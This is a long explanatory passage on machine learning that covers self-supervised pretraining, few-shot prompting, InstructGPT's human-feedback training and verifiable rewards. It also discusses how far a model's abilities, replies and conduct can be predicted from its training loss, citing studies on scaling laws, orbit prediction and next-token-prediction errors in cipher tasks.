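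The experiment probably makes the method look better than it would on uncurated images. People had collected every photograph to show one of the 1,000 classes and checked that it did, so the "unlabelled" images contained almost nothing irrelevant. A hospital's archive or a web crawl would be messier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet is well curated and suggest testing a wider range of real datasets.

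### Ten minutes of transcribed speech

In 2020, speech recognition systems needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech to work acceptably, and most of the world's nearly 7,000 languages have far less. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) pretrained a network on recordings without transcripts.

The network first turns the sound into about 49 vectors per second, each covering 25 milliseconds. The program picks 6.5% of these vectors at random and masks ten in a row starting from each one. A vector stays visible only if the program picked neither it nor any of the nine before it, which has a probability of $0.935^{10} = 0.51$. The program therefore masks about half of the recording, in gaps that last 0.3 seconds on average.

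Sound has no ready-made vocabulary of tokens to predict, as text does, so the model learns one during training. It has two lists of 320 vectors each and represents each short piece of sound by one entry from each list, which allows 102,400 combinations. For every masked position, the model must pick the right combination from 101 candidates, and the 100 wrong ones come from other masked positions in the same recording. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with these 101 candidates in place of the views in a batch. A second term in the loss rewards the model for using all the entries about equally often.

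The coarse vocabulary improved speech recognition, even though it lowered the network's score on the pretext task. When the team used the exact vectors as targets instead, the network picked the right candidate 78% of the time, up from 62%. But after fine-tuning, its word error rate, which is roughly the share of words it gets wrong, rose from 7.97% to 8.58%. Exact vectors also record the speaker's voice and the background noise, which help the network identify the right candidate but not the words.

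For their main result, Baevski and colleagues pretrained a large network on 53,200 hours of audiobooks, added an output layer that predicts letters, and fine-tuned it all on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 short recordings). The network's word error rate was 4.8% on clear recordings and 8.2% on harder ones. The table shows how the error rate on clear recordings changed with more transcripts, and how much the result depended on a separate language model that helped choose the words.

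| Transcribed speech | Word error rate without a language model (%) | With a language model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.2 | 4.8 |
| 1 hour | 17.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 hours | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 hours | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 960 hours | 2.2 | 1.8 |

With ten minutes of transcripts, the speech network alone got two words in five wrong, and the language model corrected most of those errors. The language model was also trained without labels, but on a large amount of written text, which many languages with few speakers lack.

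The ten-minute figure also excludes the transcripts that the team used to choose its settings. The team compared several training runs, and ran 128 trials to set the language model's influence, using a development set of about five hours of transcribed speech. The network itself trained on about one-thirtieth as much transcribed speech.

wav2vec 2.0's advantage over semi-supervised learning was large when transcripts were scarce and disappeared when they were plentiful. With ten hours of transcripts and the same unlabelled audio, wav2vec 2.0 got 2.6% of words wrong on clear recordings, while a method that repeatedly transcribed the audio and retrained on its own transcripts got 18.0% wrong. If such a method transcribes badly at first, it has to learn from bad transcripts. With all 960 hours of transcripts, a semi-supervised method called Noisy Student got 1.7% of words wrong and wav2vec 2.0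 got 1.8% wrong.

Later methods reduced the errors further. With ten minutes of transcripts and a small network, *data2vec* (2022) cut the error rate on clear recordings from 9.1% to 7.9%. But self-supervised models don't always outperform supervised ones. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) describes wav2vec 2.0 models as performing about as well as the best supervised models on children's speech.

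### Examples in the prompt

GPT-3, also from 2020, could take on a new task without fine-tuning. A user could write three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and let the model supply its translation. The French translations in the examples are labels in the ordinary sense, but the model receives them as input and its parameters don't change.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples of a task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score matched or beat those of models fine-tuned for the task that also answered without looking anything up. On CoQA, which tests conversations about a passage, the score rose only from 81.5 to 85.0. The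 model had most of the ability without examples, and the examples probably helped mainly by showing what kind of answer was expected.

Researchers have since tried something similar with images. In *INCISE* (2026), an unchanged pretrained model outlines instruments and anatomy in a surgical video after receiving a few annotated images from other operations. Someone still has to annotate those images, and the images have to cover what appears in the new video.

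### Some tasks still need many labels

Starting from a pretrained network is now normal practice, and recent work has measured which tasks still need many labels. Florian Philipp Stilz and colleagues measured this for surgery in 2026 with a model called SURGE, which Maier (2026) describes in *Where More Labels Stop Helping*. They continued DINOv3's self-supervised training on more than 30 million frames of surgical video, covering 132 procedures. They then left the network unchanged and fitted linear probes for fifteen benchmarks, with training data ranging from one annotated video to the full training set.

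For some tasks, the larger SURGE model did about as well with one annotated video as with many. It divided scenes from prostate operations into instruments and organs with an overlap score of 76.7% after one video, and seven more hardly changed the score. The same was true for recognising the phases of a gastric bypass. A single video can contain many annotated frames, though, so this is still far more than one label.

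Performance on other tasks kept improving as labels were added. In one of them, the model must name an instrument, its action and its target, such as a grasper pulling on the gallbladder. On prostate operations, the score rose from 20.3 with one labelled video to about 38 with fourteen, or roughly 4 to 5 points each time the number of videos doubled. The model also needed many labels to judge whether a surgeon had exposed the gallbladder's structures well enough to cut safely, a judgement that matters more to the patient than recognising the phase of an operation.

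A linear probe has few parameters to fit, so it might stop improving early on any task. Stilz and colleagues checked this by also training parts of the network. Scores rose, by 15.5 points over earlier methods on one benchmark for naming instruments and actions, but they still levelled off early on the easy tasks and not on the hard ones. The team calls this difference a "reasoning gap". Maier notes that the hard tasks also have denser and more structured annotations, which could instead explain the difference. Either way, a hospital that pays for annotation would do best to spend most of that money on the tasks where scores are still rising.

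Medical scans show similar variation. *VoxForge* (2026) describes a general model for MRI, CT and PET scans, which its developers also tested without changing it. On one CT benchmark, VoxForge used a tenth of the labels and matched SPECTRE, a rival model that used all of them. On a set of heart scans, it needed a quarter of the labels to come within half a point of another rival, nnF-ViT, which used all of them.

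### When supervised or semi-supervised training is the better choice

If labels are plentiful and the network is small, pretraining may add nothing. When trained on every ImageNet label, Chen and colleagues' smallest network scored 76.6% with supervised training alone and 76.3% with pretraining first. But pretraining raised their largest network's score from 80.5% to 83.1%. A company with millions of labelled transactions and a small fraud detector should probably try supervised training alone first.

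Semi-supervised training makes sense when no suitable pretrained network exists and the developer can't afford to train one. MixMatch did best under those conditions in the medical comparison by Huang and colleagues, and FixMatch's lead over a pretrained network of the same size also supports this. Semi-supervised training may also be safer when the pretext task discards information the final task needs, as with the tomatoes whose ripeness depends on colour. Training on labels then encourages the network to keep colour information, as long as the consistency loss doesn't also rely on distorting colour.

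Pretraining can also give mixed results on tasks that already have good methods. BridgeRNA, a model that NASA pretrained on unlabelled gene-activity data, predicted cancer patients' survival better than at least one of two other methods for 21 of 32 cancer types. It beat both for eight.

Developers can also combine the approaches by using fine-tuned networks to label the remaining data for a final model, as Chen and colleagues did with SimCLRv2 and Zhang and colleagues did later. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) uses the large model only to produce pseudo-labels, or guesses at the missing labels, without fine-tuning it. A smaller network can then learn from the pseudo-labels and the few true labels. This saves computing time but requires a method that works even when some of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

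### Human work in pretraining

People wrote most of the text that language models train on. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training datasets of 64 language models. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the datasets would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training runs. At the same rates, the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on would cost about $56 billion, though developers may have repeated some of that text or had models write it.

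The estimate is far too low for good writing. It values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but one edition cost $32 million to produce. However, people wrote most web pages for their own reasons, so the cost of replacing the text isn't what a developer would have to pay for it. The estimate is better evidence of how much human work pretraining uses than of what anyone owes for that work.

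People's judgements also affect which text a model is trained on. GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to distinguish raw web pages from a collection of better text, which included pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They then kept mostly pages that resembled the better text. For FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset from 2024, people wrote instructions describing what counts as educational, and a language model used them to rate about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The developers trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, used it to score the rest of the crawl, which contained billions of pages, and kept pages that scored at least 3.

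Image models depend on similar judgements, such as the selection of DINOv3's photographs and the choice of alterations that a network should ignore.

A developer who trains a model without labels still needs some to test whether it works. The TriviaQA scores depend on correct answers that people had written down, and wav2vec 2.0's settings were chosen using transcribed recordings.

### InstructGPT

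A base model continues text, which is often different from doing what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Bigger models don't necessarily fix this, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out. Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used their judgements to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

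1. The contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which replies they preferred.
3. The language model wrote replies to about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody had written or ranked anything. Reinforcement learning adjusted it towards replies that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step.

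The reward model gives each reply a score $r$. For a pair in which the contractor preferred reply $w$ to reply $l$, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, $\sigma$ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Ranking four replies gives six such pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The scores then let the team train on prompts that no contractor had seen.

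The InstructGPT models are GPT-3 models fine-tuned using a few tens of thousands of labelled prompts. Contractors preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, so in their judgement the labelled data improved replies more than a hundredfold increase in size did. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

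The kind of label mattered more than the number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, those models did slightly worse than the one fine-tuned on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

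These labels record preferences, which vary from person to person. Two contractors ranked a pair of replies the same way about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings it was trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues say their method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

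### The market for human judgement

In 2020, Chen and colleagues warned that methods like theirs could deprive people who label data of income, at least temporarily. Mechanical Turk closed in 2026, but by then the labelling market had largely moved towards more skilled work. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the two companies through which OpenAI had hired InstructGPT's contractors. That October, investors valued Mercor at $10 billion. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material for AI companies.

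### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the contractor who ranks replies. It can check the final answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. The model makes several attempts, and training favours the ones that pass. In a common version, each attempt's training weight is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards the right attempts with a weight of 0.75 and away from the wrong ones with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

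DeepSeek made the method widely known in January 2025 by using it to train R1-Zero from a base model without human demonstrations. The model's score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

This saves a lot of human work, because one known answer can be used to grade any number of attempts and nobody has to write out a solution. But the known answer is usually a label that a person provided, and programmers write many of the tests for code. Formal proofs come closest to needing no labels. A proof checker can verify every step without a reference answer, though someone still has to choose what to prove and state it correctly.

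No such program can check whether a letter to a grieving customer strikes the right tone, or whether medical advice suits a particular patient. Developers can have another language model grade such replies against a written list of criteria, which is cheaper than asking a doctor each time. A doctor may still have to write the list and check some of the grades, which is part of the work that companies like Mercor sell.

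## What does the training signal fix, and what does it leave open?

The training signal fixes what a perfect language model would predict on text like its training text. It fixes much less about what a real model can do, how it will answer a particular prompt, or how it will behave in a situation unlike any in that text.

When people ask whether a model is predictable, they may mean four different things. Suppose a company is about to train a language model. It might want to know:

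- the average loss: how surprised will the model be, per token, by web pages it hasn't seen?
- the ability on a named task: how many of 1,000 three-digit additions will it get right?
- the reply to a given prompt: what will it write when a customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together?
- conduct in a new situation: what will it do when a firm gives it control of a mailbox and a budget, a job that no document in its training text describes?

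Scaling laws predict the loss fairly accurately before training starts. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that a model's abilities and outputs can't be predicted as accurately. They described four features of large generative models: general performance improves smoothly with scale, specific abilities can appear abruptly, users can enter anything they like, and the output is hard to predict even for a fixed input. They acknowledged that others had made each point before and presented the combination as their contribution. Some of the argument's premises are much stronger than others.

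### The loss is an average

Take a single context $x$, such as "She ordered a". Let $q(y|x)$ be how often token $y$ really comes next, and $p(y|x)$ the probability the model gives it. The expected loss in this context has two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y|x)\ln p(y|x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y|x)\ln q(y|x)}_{H(x)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q(y|x)\ln\frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x)}}_{D(x)}$$

$H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can reduce. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't be negative, because $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, and so

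$$-D(x) = \sum_y q\,\ln\frac{p}{q} \;\le\; \sum_y q\left(\frac{p}{q} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0$$

It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same for every token.

Suppose "coffee" follows "She ordered a" 60% of the time, "taxi" 30% and "pizza" 10%. The entropy of this distribution is 0.90 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10, so its divergence from the true distribution is 0.20. A model that puts 0.98 on "coffee" and 0.01 on each of the others has a loss of 1.85, although it ranks the most likely word first. Only a model that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reaches the minimum loss of 0.90.

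The loss that training reduces averages this over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text:

$$L = \sum_x w(x)\,\big[H(x) + D(x)\big]$$

The lowest possible loss is the average entropy, which the constant $E$ in the scaling law estimates. To reach it, a model has to reproduce the text's own probabilities in every context that occurs.

A serious objection to the idea that an average leaves a lot open is that the best possible average fixes every individual result. If the average exam mark is 100%, every pupil scored 100%. Similarly, if a model reached the minimum possible average loss, its output would be fixed exactly for every input that the training text could contain.

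But real models stop short of the minimum loss, and the average loss doesn't show how their errors are spread across contexts. A model whose average loss is 0.05 nats too high might be off by 0.05 nats in every context. It might also be perfect in 99% of contexts and off by 5 nats in the rest, which is like giving the right token less than a hundredth of its true probability.

Another practical difficulty is that nobody knows $q$. A thirty-word prompt has probably never occurred before, so a developer can't look up how often each continuation follows it. Ganguli and colleagues note that even the average entropy is hard to estimate in advance, and that important abilities may appear as models approach it. The ideal output is also a set of probabilities, so even someone who knew them exactly couldn't tell which reply would come next. A perfect model that draws its words at random from those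 probabilities would still write "taxi" three times in ten.

### One ability is a tiny share of the average

A model can get much better at arithmetic while its average loss hardly changes. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum, raising the probability of those answers from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by only $10^{-6} \times 2.2 \approx 0.000002$ nats. A developer who tracks the loss to three decimal places won't notice, because it would take about 450 improvements of this size to lower the loss by 0.001.

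Ganguli and colleagues explain abrupt gains by pointing out that any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. They compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Averaging smooths out variation whenever the parts vary independently. If a model had 10,000 abilities with equal shares of the loss, and each strayed from its trend by 0.5 nats, the average would stray by only $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$ nats.

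The clearest example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's models for writing programs hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size next doubled.

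The addition scores look especially abrupt because there was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Researchers also disagree about how much such jumps depend on the scoring method.

Tokens that make up a tiny share of the average loss can still provide a strong training signal. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum, a training text of 10 trillion tokens contains 10 million answers. Improvement on these would barely show in the average, but the developer could detect it by collecting a few thousand sums, measuring the loss on those alone and plotting how it changes with scale.

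Abilities are also far from independent. Ganguli and colleagues accept that a lower loss is associated with better results on many tasks, and models that reach the same loss on the same data tend to have similar abilities. The calculation shows that one ability can jump while the average changes smoothly, but not how often this happens.

### Models with equal loss can differ elsewhere

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether models with the same loss can differ in what they have learned. They needed to know the lowest possible loss, so they generated their own training text from random grammars, a simple process with hidden states, or an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. They trained models to predict masked tokens until the loss was close to the minimum. Then they used linear probes to test the models' representations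 on other tasks, such as identifying the hidden grammatical structure of a sentence.

The table shows three models for the grammar text, where the minimum loss was 3.196. The tasks involve different parts of the sentence structure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to spoil the representation | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
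| The correct probabilities, used as the representation | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The last model is a kind of look-up table. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst results, because a linear probe can't extract the sentence's structure from the probabilities of a missing word. Similarly, Saunshi and colleagues found that GPT-2's own representation was more useful to a classifier than its word probabilities.

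Less artificial differences had similar effects. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the text from hidden states and 2.0 on the text from a language model. Accuracy also kept rising for a while after the loss stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues connect these results to how flat the loss is around the final parameters. If someone added random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter of a model at the minimum, the loss would rise by about

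$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H})$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up its diagonal. The trace was 8.0 for an ordinary model and 19.3 for a spoiled one, so the same noise would do 2.4 times as much damage to the second. Ordinary training tends towards flat regions. Text is uncertain, so even a perfect model is surprised by individual tokens, and each batch keeps pushing the parameters around. Under some technical assumptions, the team proved that this noise moves the parameters through the set of equally good solutions towards the flatter ones.

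One example is a toy language in which every sentence has as many opening as closing brackets. A model can fill in a hidden bracket by counting the others, or by combining many random features whose errors happen to cancel. Both methods solve the pretext task perfectly. The counting solution still works when the task is to report the surplus of one kind of bracket in strings that break the rule. It is also the flattest solution, meaning that small changes to its weights raise the loss least.

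The experiments used artificial text and found differences of only a few percentage points, and no model trained on real text is known to be this close to its minimum loss. They measured what a probe can extract from a model, which may differ even between models whose predictions are nearly identical. Larger models and those trained for longer did better, so a developer who knows a model's size and how it was trained can predict more than the loss alone allows. Supervised models can also differ where the training signal doesn't constrain them, which researchers call underspecification.

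### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained those paths by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests whether a model that predicts orbits also learns this force.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is

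$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

with $m_1$ and $m_2$ the masses and $r$ the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them correct. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the method of searching wasn't to blame.

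The team found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on 64 squares. Models that had learned to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves chose a legal one about 90% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. To predict moves, a model only needs enough information about the board to work out which moves are legal. A separate test measured whether models treated different sequences of moves alike when they led to the same position, as a good model should. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71.

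Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on rules of thumb that work for one task but fail on another. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to a more specific cause. The original model read each coordinate as one of 7,000 possible tokens. Each token started with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe of these vectors recovered only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. A model with such a poor map of positions can hardly work out distances, let alone a force that depends on their squares. In smaller experiments, a model with twice as many possible tokens needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

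They made three changes. They gave the model plain coordinates instead of tokens, and they added noise to its inputs during training so that it would cope better with its own small errors. With these two changes it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. The third change was to let the model see only the most recent positions, and it then learned to represent forces. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

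$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. The last two positions and the force are therefore enough. A model that can see a long stretch of the orbit can simply continue the curve.

The Keplerian and Newtonian models were trained to predict the same kind of orbits, and the length of the window determined which solution each found. This supports the premise that accurate prediction does not determine the underlying solution. It also weakens the pessimistic reading of the original experiment, because researchers who understood the design could explain the failure and correct it. However, they knew in advance which law they wanted the model to find, and nobody knows this for most of what language models learn.

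### Use departs from the training text

In the formula for the average loss, $w(x)$ is zero for any context $x$ that never occurs in training, so the model's output for that context has no effect on the loss. Training still changes that output, but only as a side effect of learning from other contexts, because the model uses the same parameters for every context.

Models reach such contexts partly through their own mistakes. When a language model generates a reply, it continues its own words instead of text that people wrote. If each token has a 1% chance of being one no writer would have chosen, the chance of at least one such token in a 100-token reply is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. After that token, the model is continuing a text unlike those it learned from. Adding noise to the orbit model's inputs addressed this problem by training it on slightly wrong positions.

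Users also deliberately take models beyond their intended uses. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any subject, which gave them access to most of what GPT-3 could do.

To show how an unplanned ability might do harm, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether people who had been arrested would reoffend within two years. They stressed that no one should use language models for this. The data covered more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program. The models received a short description of each defendant and a few examples.

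Larger models were more accurate, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Larger models were also more biased. The researchers measured how often each system wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend, and divided the rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants. A fair system would score 1, and COMPAS scored 1.92. The largest model scored 1.5 when the description left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when it included it. The model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS, though, wrongly flagging 30% of Black defendants, compared with 45%.

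No one had trained the models for this task, and a developer would have had no reason to test for it. Accuracy rose with model size, so someone who had thought of the question might have forecast the ability by testing smaller models and extending the trend. But there are far too many possible questions to test them all. Ganguli and colleagues warn that data of this kind contain measurement errors and biases, which limits what the experiment can show about real courts.

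Some uses of a model are closer to its training than others. The web includes court reports, crime statistics and a great deal of prejudice, so the recidivism prompts weren't wholly unlike the models' training data. Developers can also make training more like use. OpenAI's contractors wrote replies to the kinds of requests that customers send, which brought many new contexts into InstructGPT's training. This helps with the uses that developers know about, but customers keep finding others.

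### Failures that follow from the objective

The training signal gives some information about particular abilities, and people can use it to predict where a model will fail. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the objective of next-token prediction, also called autoregression, to the mistakes a model should make on quite different tasks.

One of their tasks was decoding a simple cipher called rot-13, in which every letter moves 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one solution, so it shouldn't matter whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. But Bayes' rule gives the probability of an output as

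$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

For a model that understood the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong message, and the second wouldn't matter. A real model is less certain. Suppose it assigns the first factor 0.6 for the right message and 0.1 for a wrong one, but the wrong message is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The products are in the ratio 0.6 to 10, so the model gives the wrong message 94% of the probability. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model carries out this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.

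They drew three predictions from this analysis. Models should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and better on tasks that are common on the web than on equally simple rare ones. They should also do somewhat better when the input is likely, though this should matter less. To test the effect of likely text, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result to get the least likely version. GPT-4's results matched the predictions:

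| Task | Favourable case | Accuracy (%) | Unfavourable case | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | likely answer | 51 | unlikely answer | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | likely answer | 97 | unlikely answer | 53 |
| Writing in rot-13 | likely input | 21 | unlikely input | 11 |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | most common version | 42 | rare version | 23 |

The mistakes often looked like ordinary text. When asked to decode a message in rot-12, a cipher more than 100 times rarer online than rot-13, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Similarly, GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

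In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models, including Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and again found that probability had strong effects.

This is good evidence that the objective helps to forecast abilities, even on tasks that look nothing like predicting text. But the forecasts are only comparative. McCoy and colleagues could predict that unlikely sentences would be harder to decode, but they needed the experiment to find out that accuracy would be 13%. They also chose tasks on which they expected errors, and they left the effects of post-training for later work.

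### What changes when models reason first

Post-training might remove these effects, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not they are likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. OpenAI released this model in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in writing before answering.

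The o1 model did much better than the earlier models, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, partly because o1 got nearly everything right. Some of the difference came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with the letter "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

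The length of the model's reasoning was another measure of difficulty. The model formed acronyms with 100% accuracy when using the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is much rarer on the web.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect persists. The model still writes its reasoning by predicting tokens, and it may be more likely to produce reasoning that ends in a plausible answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports behaviour that fits the second explanation. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer because it "does not make sense in English". When asked to write a message in a cipher with a shift of 3, it got the intermediate steps right but the final answer wrong. The theory predicts this kind of mistake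 because coded text is a very unlikely output, though this is only one example.

A better prompt can reduce the effect. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that works out a general strategy for a task and includes it in the instructions. The method helped more with rare shifts than with common ones, perhaps because the instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. But at a shift of 10, it clearly improved Llama 3.1 405B's results and worsened GPT-4o's. The training objective explains why rare shifts are harder in general, but not why the same change in wording helped one model and hurt another.

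The models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models. A model that can run code could also decode the message with a short program, and its accuracy would then hardly depend on how likely the sentence is.

### What the argument establishes

Nobody can deduce a model's abilities, replies or conduct from its average loss alone. Developers may still be able to predict them, because they usually have other evidence, such as the loss on one kind of text, the results of smaller models, and the design of the network. McCoy and colleagues made their predictions using only the training objective and some knowledge of which texts and tasks are common.

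How much this evidence helps depends on what the developer wants to predict. If they can name an ability in advance, they can test for it on smaller models first. The reply to a single prompt is harder to predict, because even if the developer knows the exact probabilities, the words are chosen at random unless the developer always takes the most likely token. Behaviour in situations unlike the training text has no weight in the loss, so a more accurate scaling law would not help predict it. Predicting it requires an assumption about how the model generalises, and the orbit experiments show that generalisation can depend on something as incidental as how many past positions the model receives as input.

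## Can a model's abilities be forecast from its training loss?

Developers can forecast a large model's loss accurately from small ones, and can often forecast its average score over many tasks. Its score on a single task is much harder to predict. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the way they score the tests.

### Forecasting the loss

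Developers estimate the constants in the scaling law for loss from small trial runs, so the accuracy of a forecast depends on those runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size, the best losses followed no visible law, and with 16 they were still too noisy to fit. With 64, the law was visible but its forecasts were weak. The forecasts became accurate only with 256 combinations.

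The law describes the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach, and a badly tuned run ends above it. Small models are the easiest to tune badly. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding such a combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Extra tries take little compute for small models, though, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

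Even a well-tuned law has a limited range. The forecasts held up at about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. Further out, they depend more and more on $E$, the loss that no amount of scale removes, which is hard to estimate from small models because their own loss is still far above it. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, that differ in where certain layers go. The fits predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own $E$, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same $E$. The two assumptions gave similarly good forecasts for the largest models in that comparison, so the results didn't show which design would be better at much larger sizes.

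A forecast also has to allow for repeated or paraphrased text, which the usual formula counts as fresh. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, correct for this with a factor $\eta$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{b}}$$

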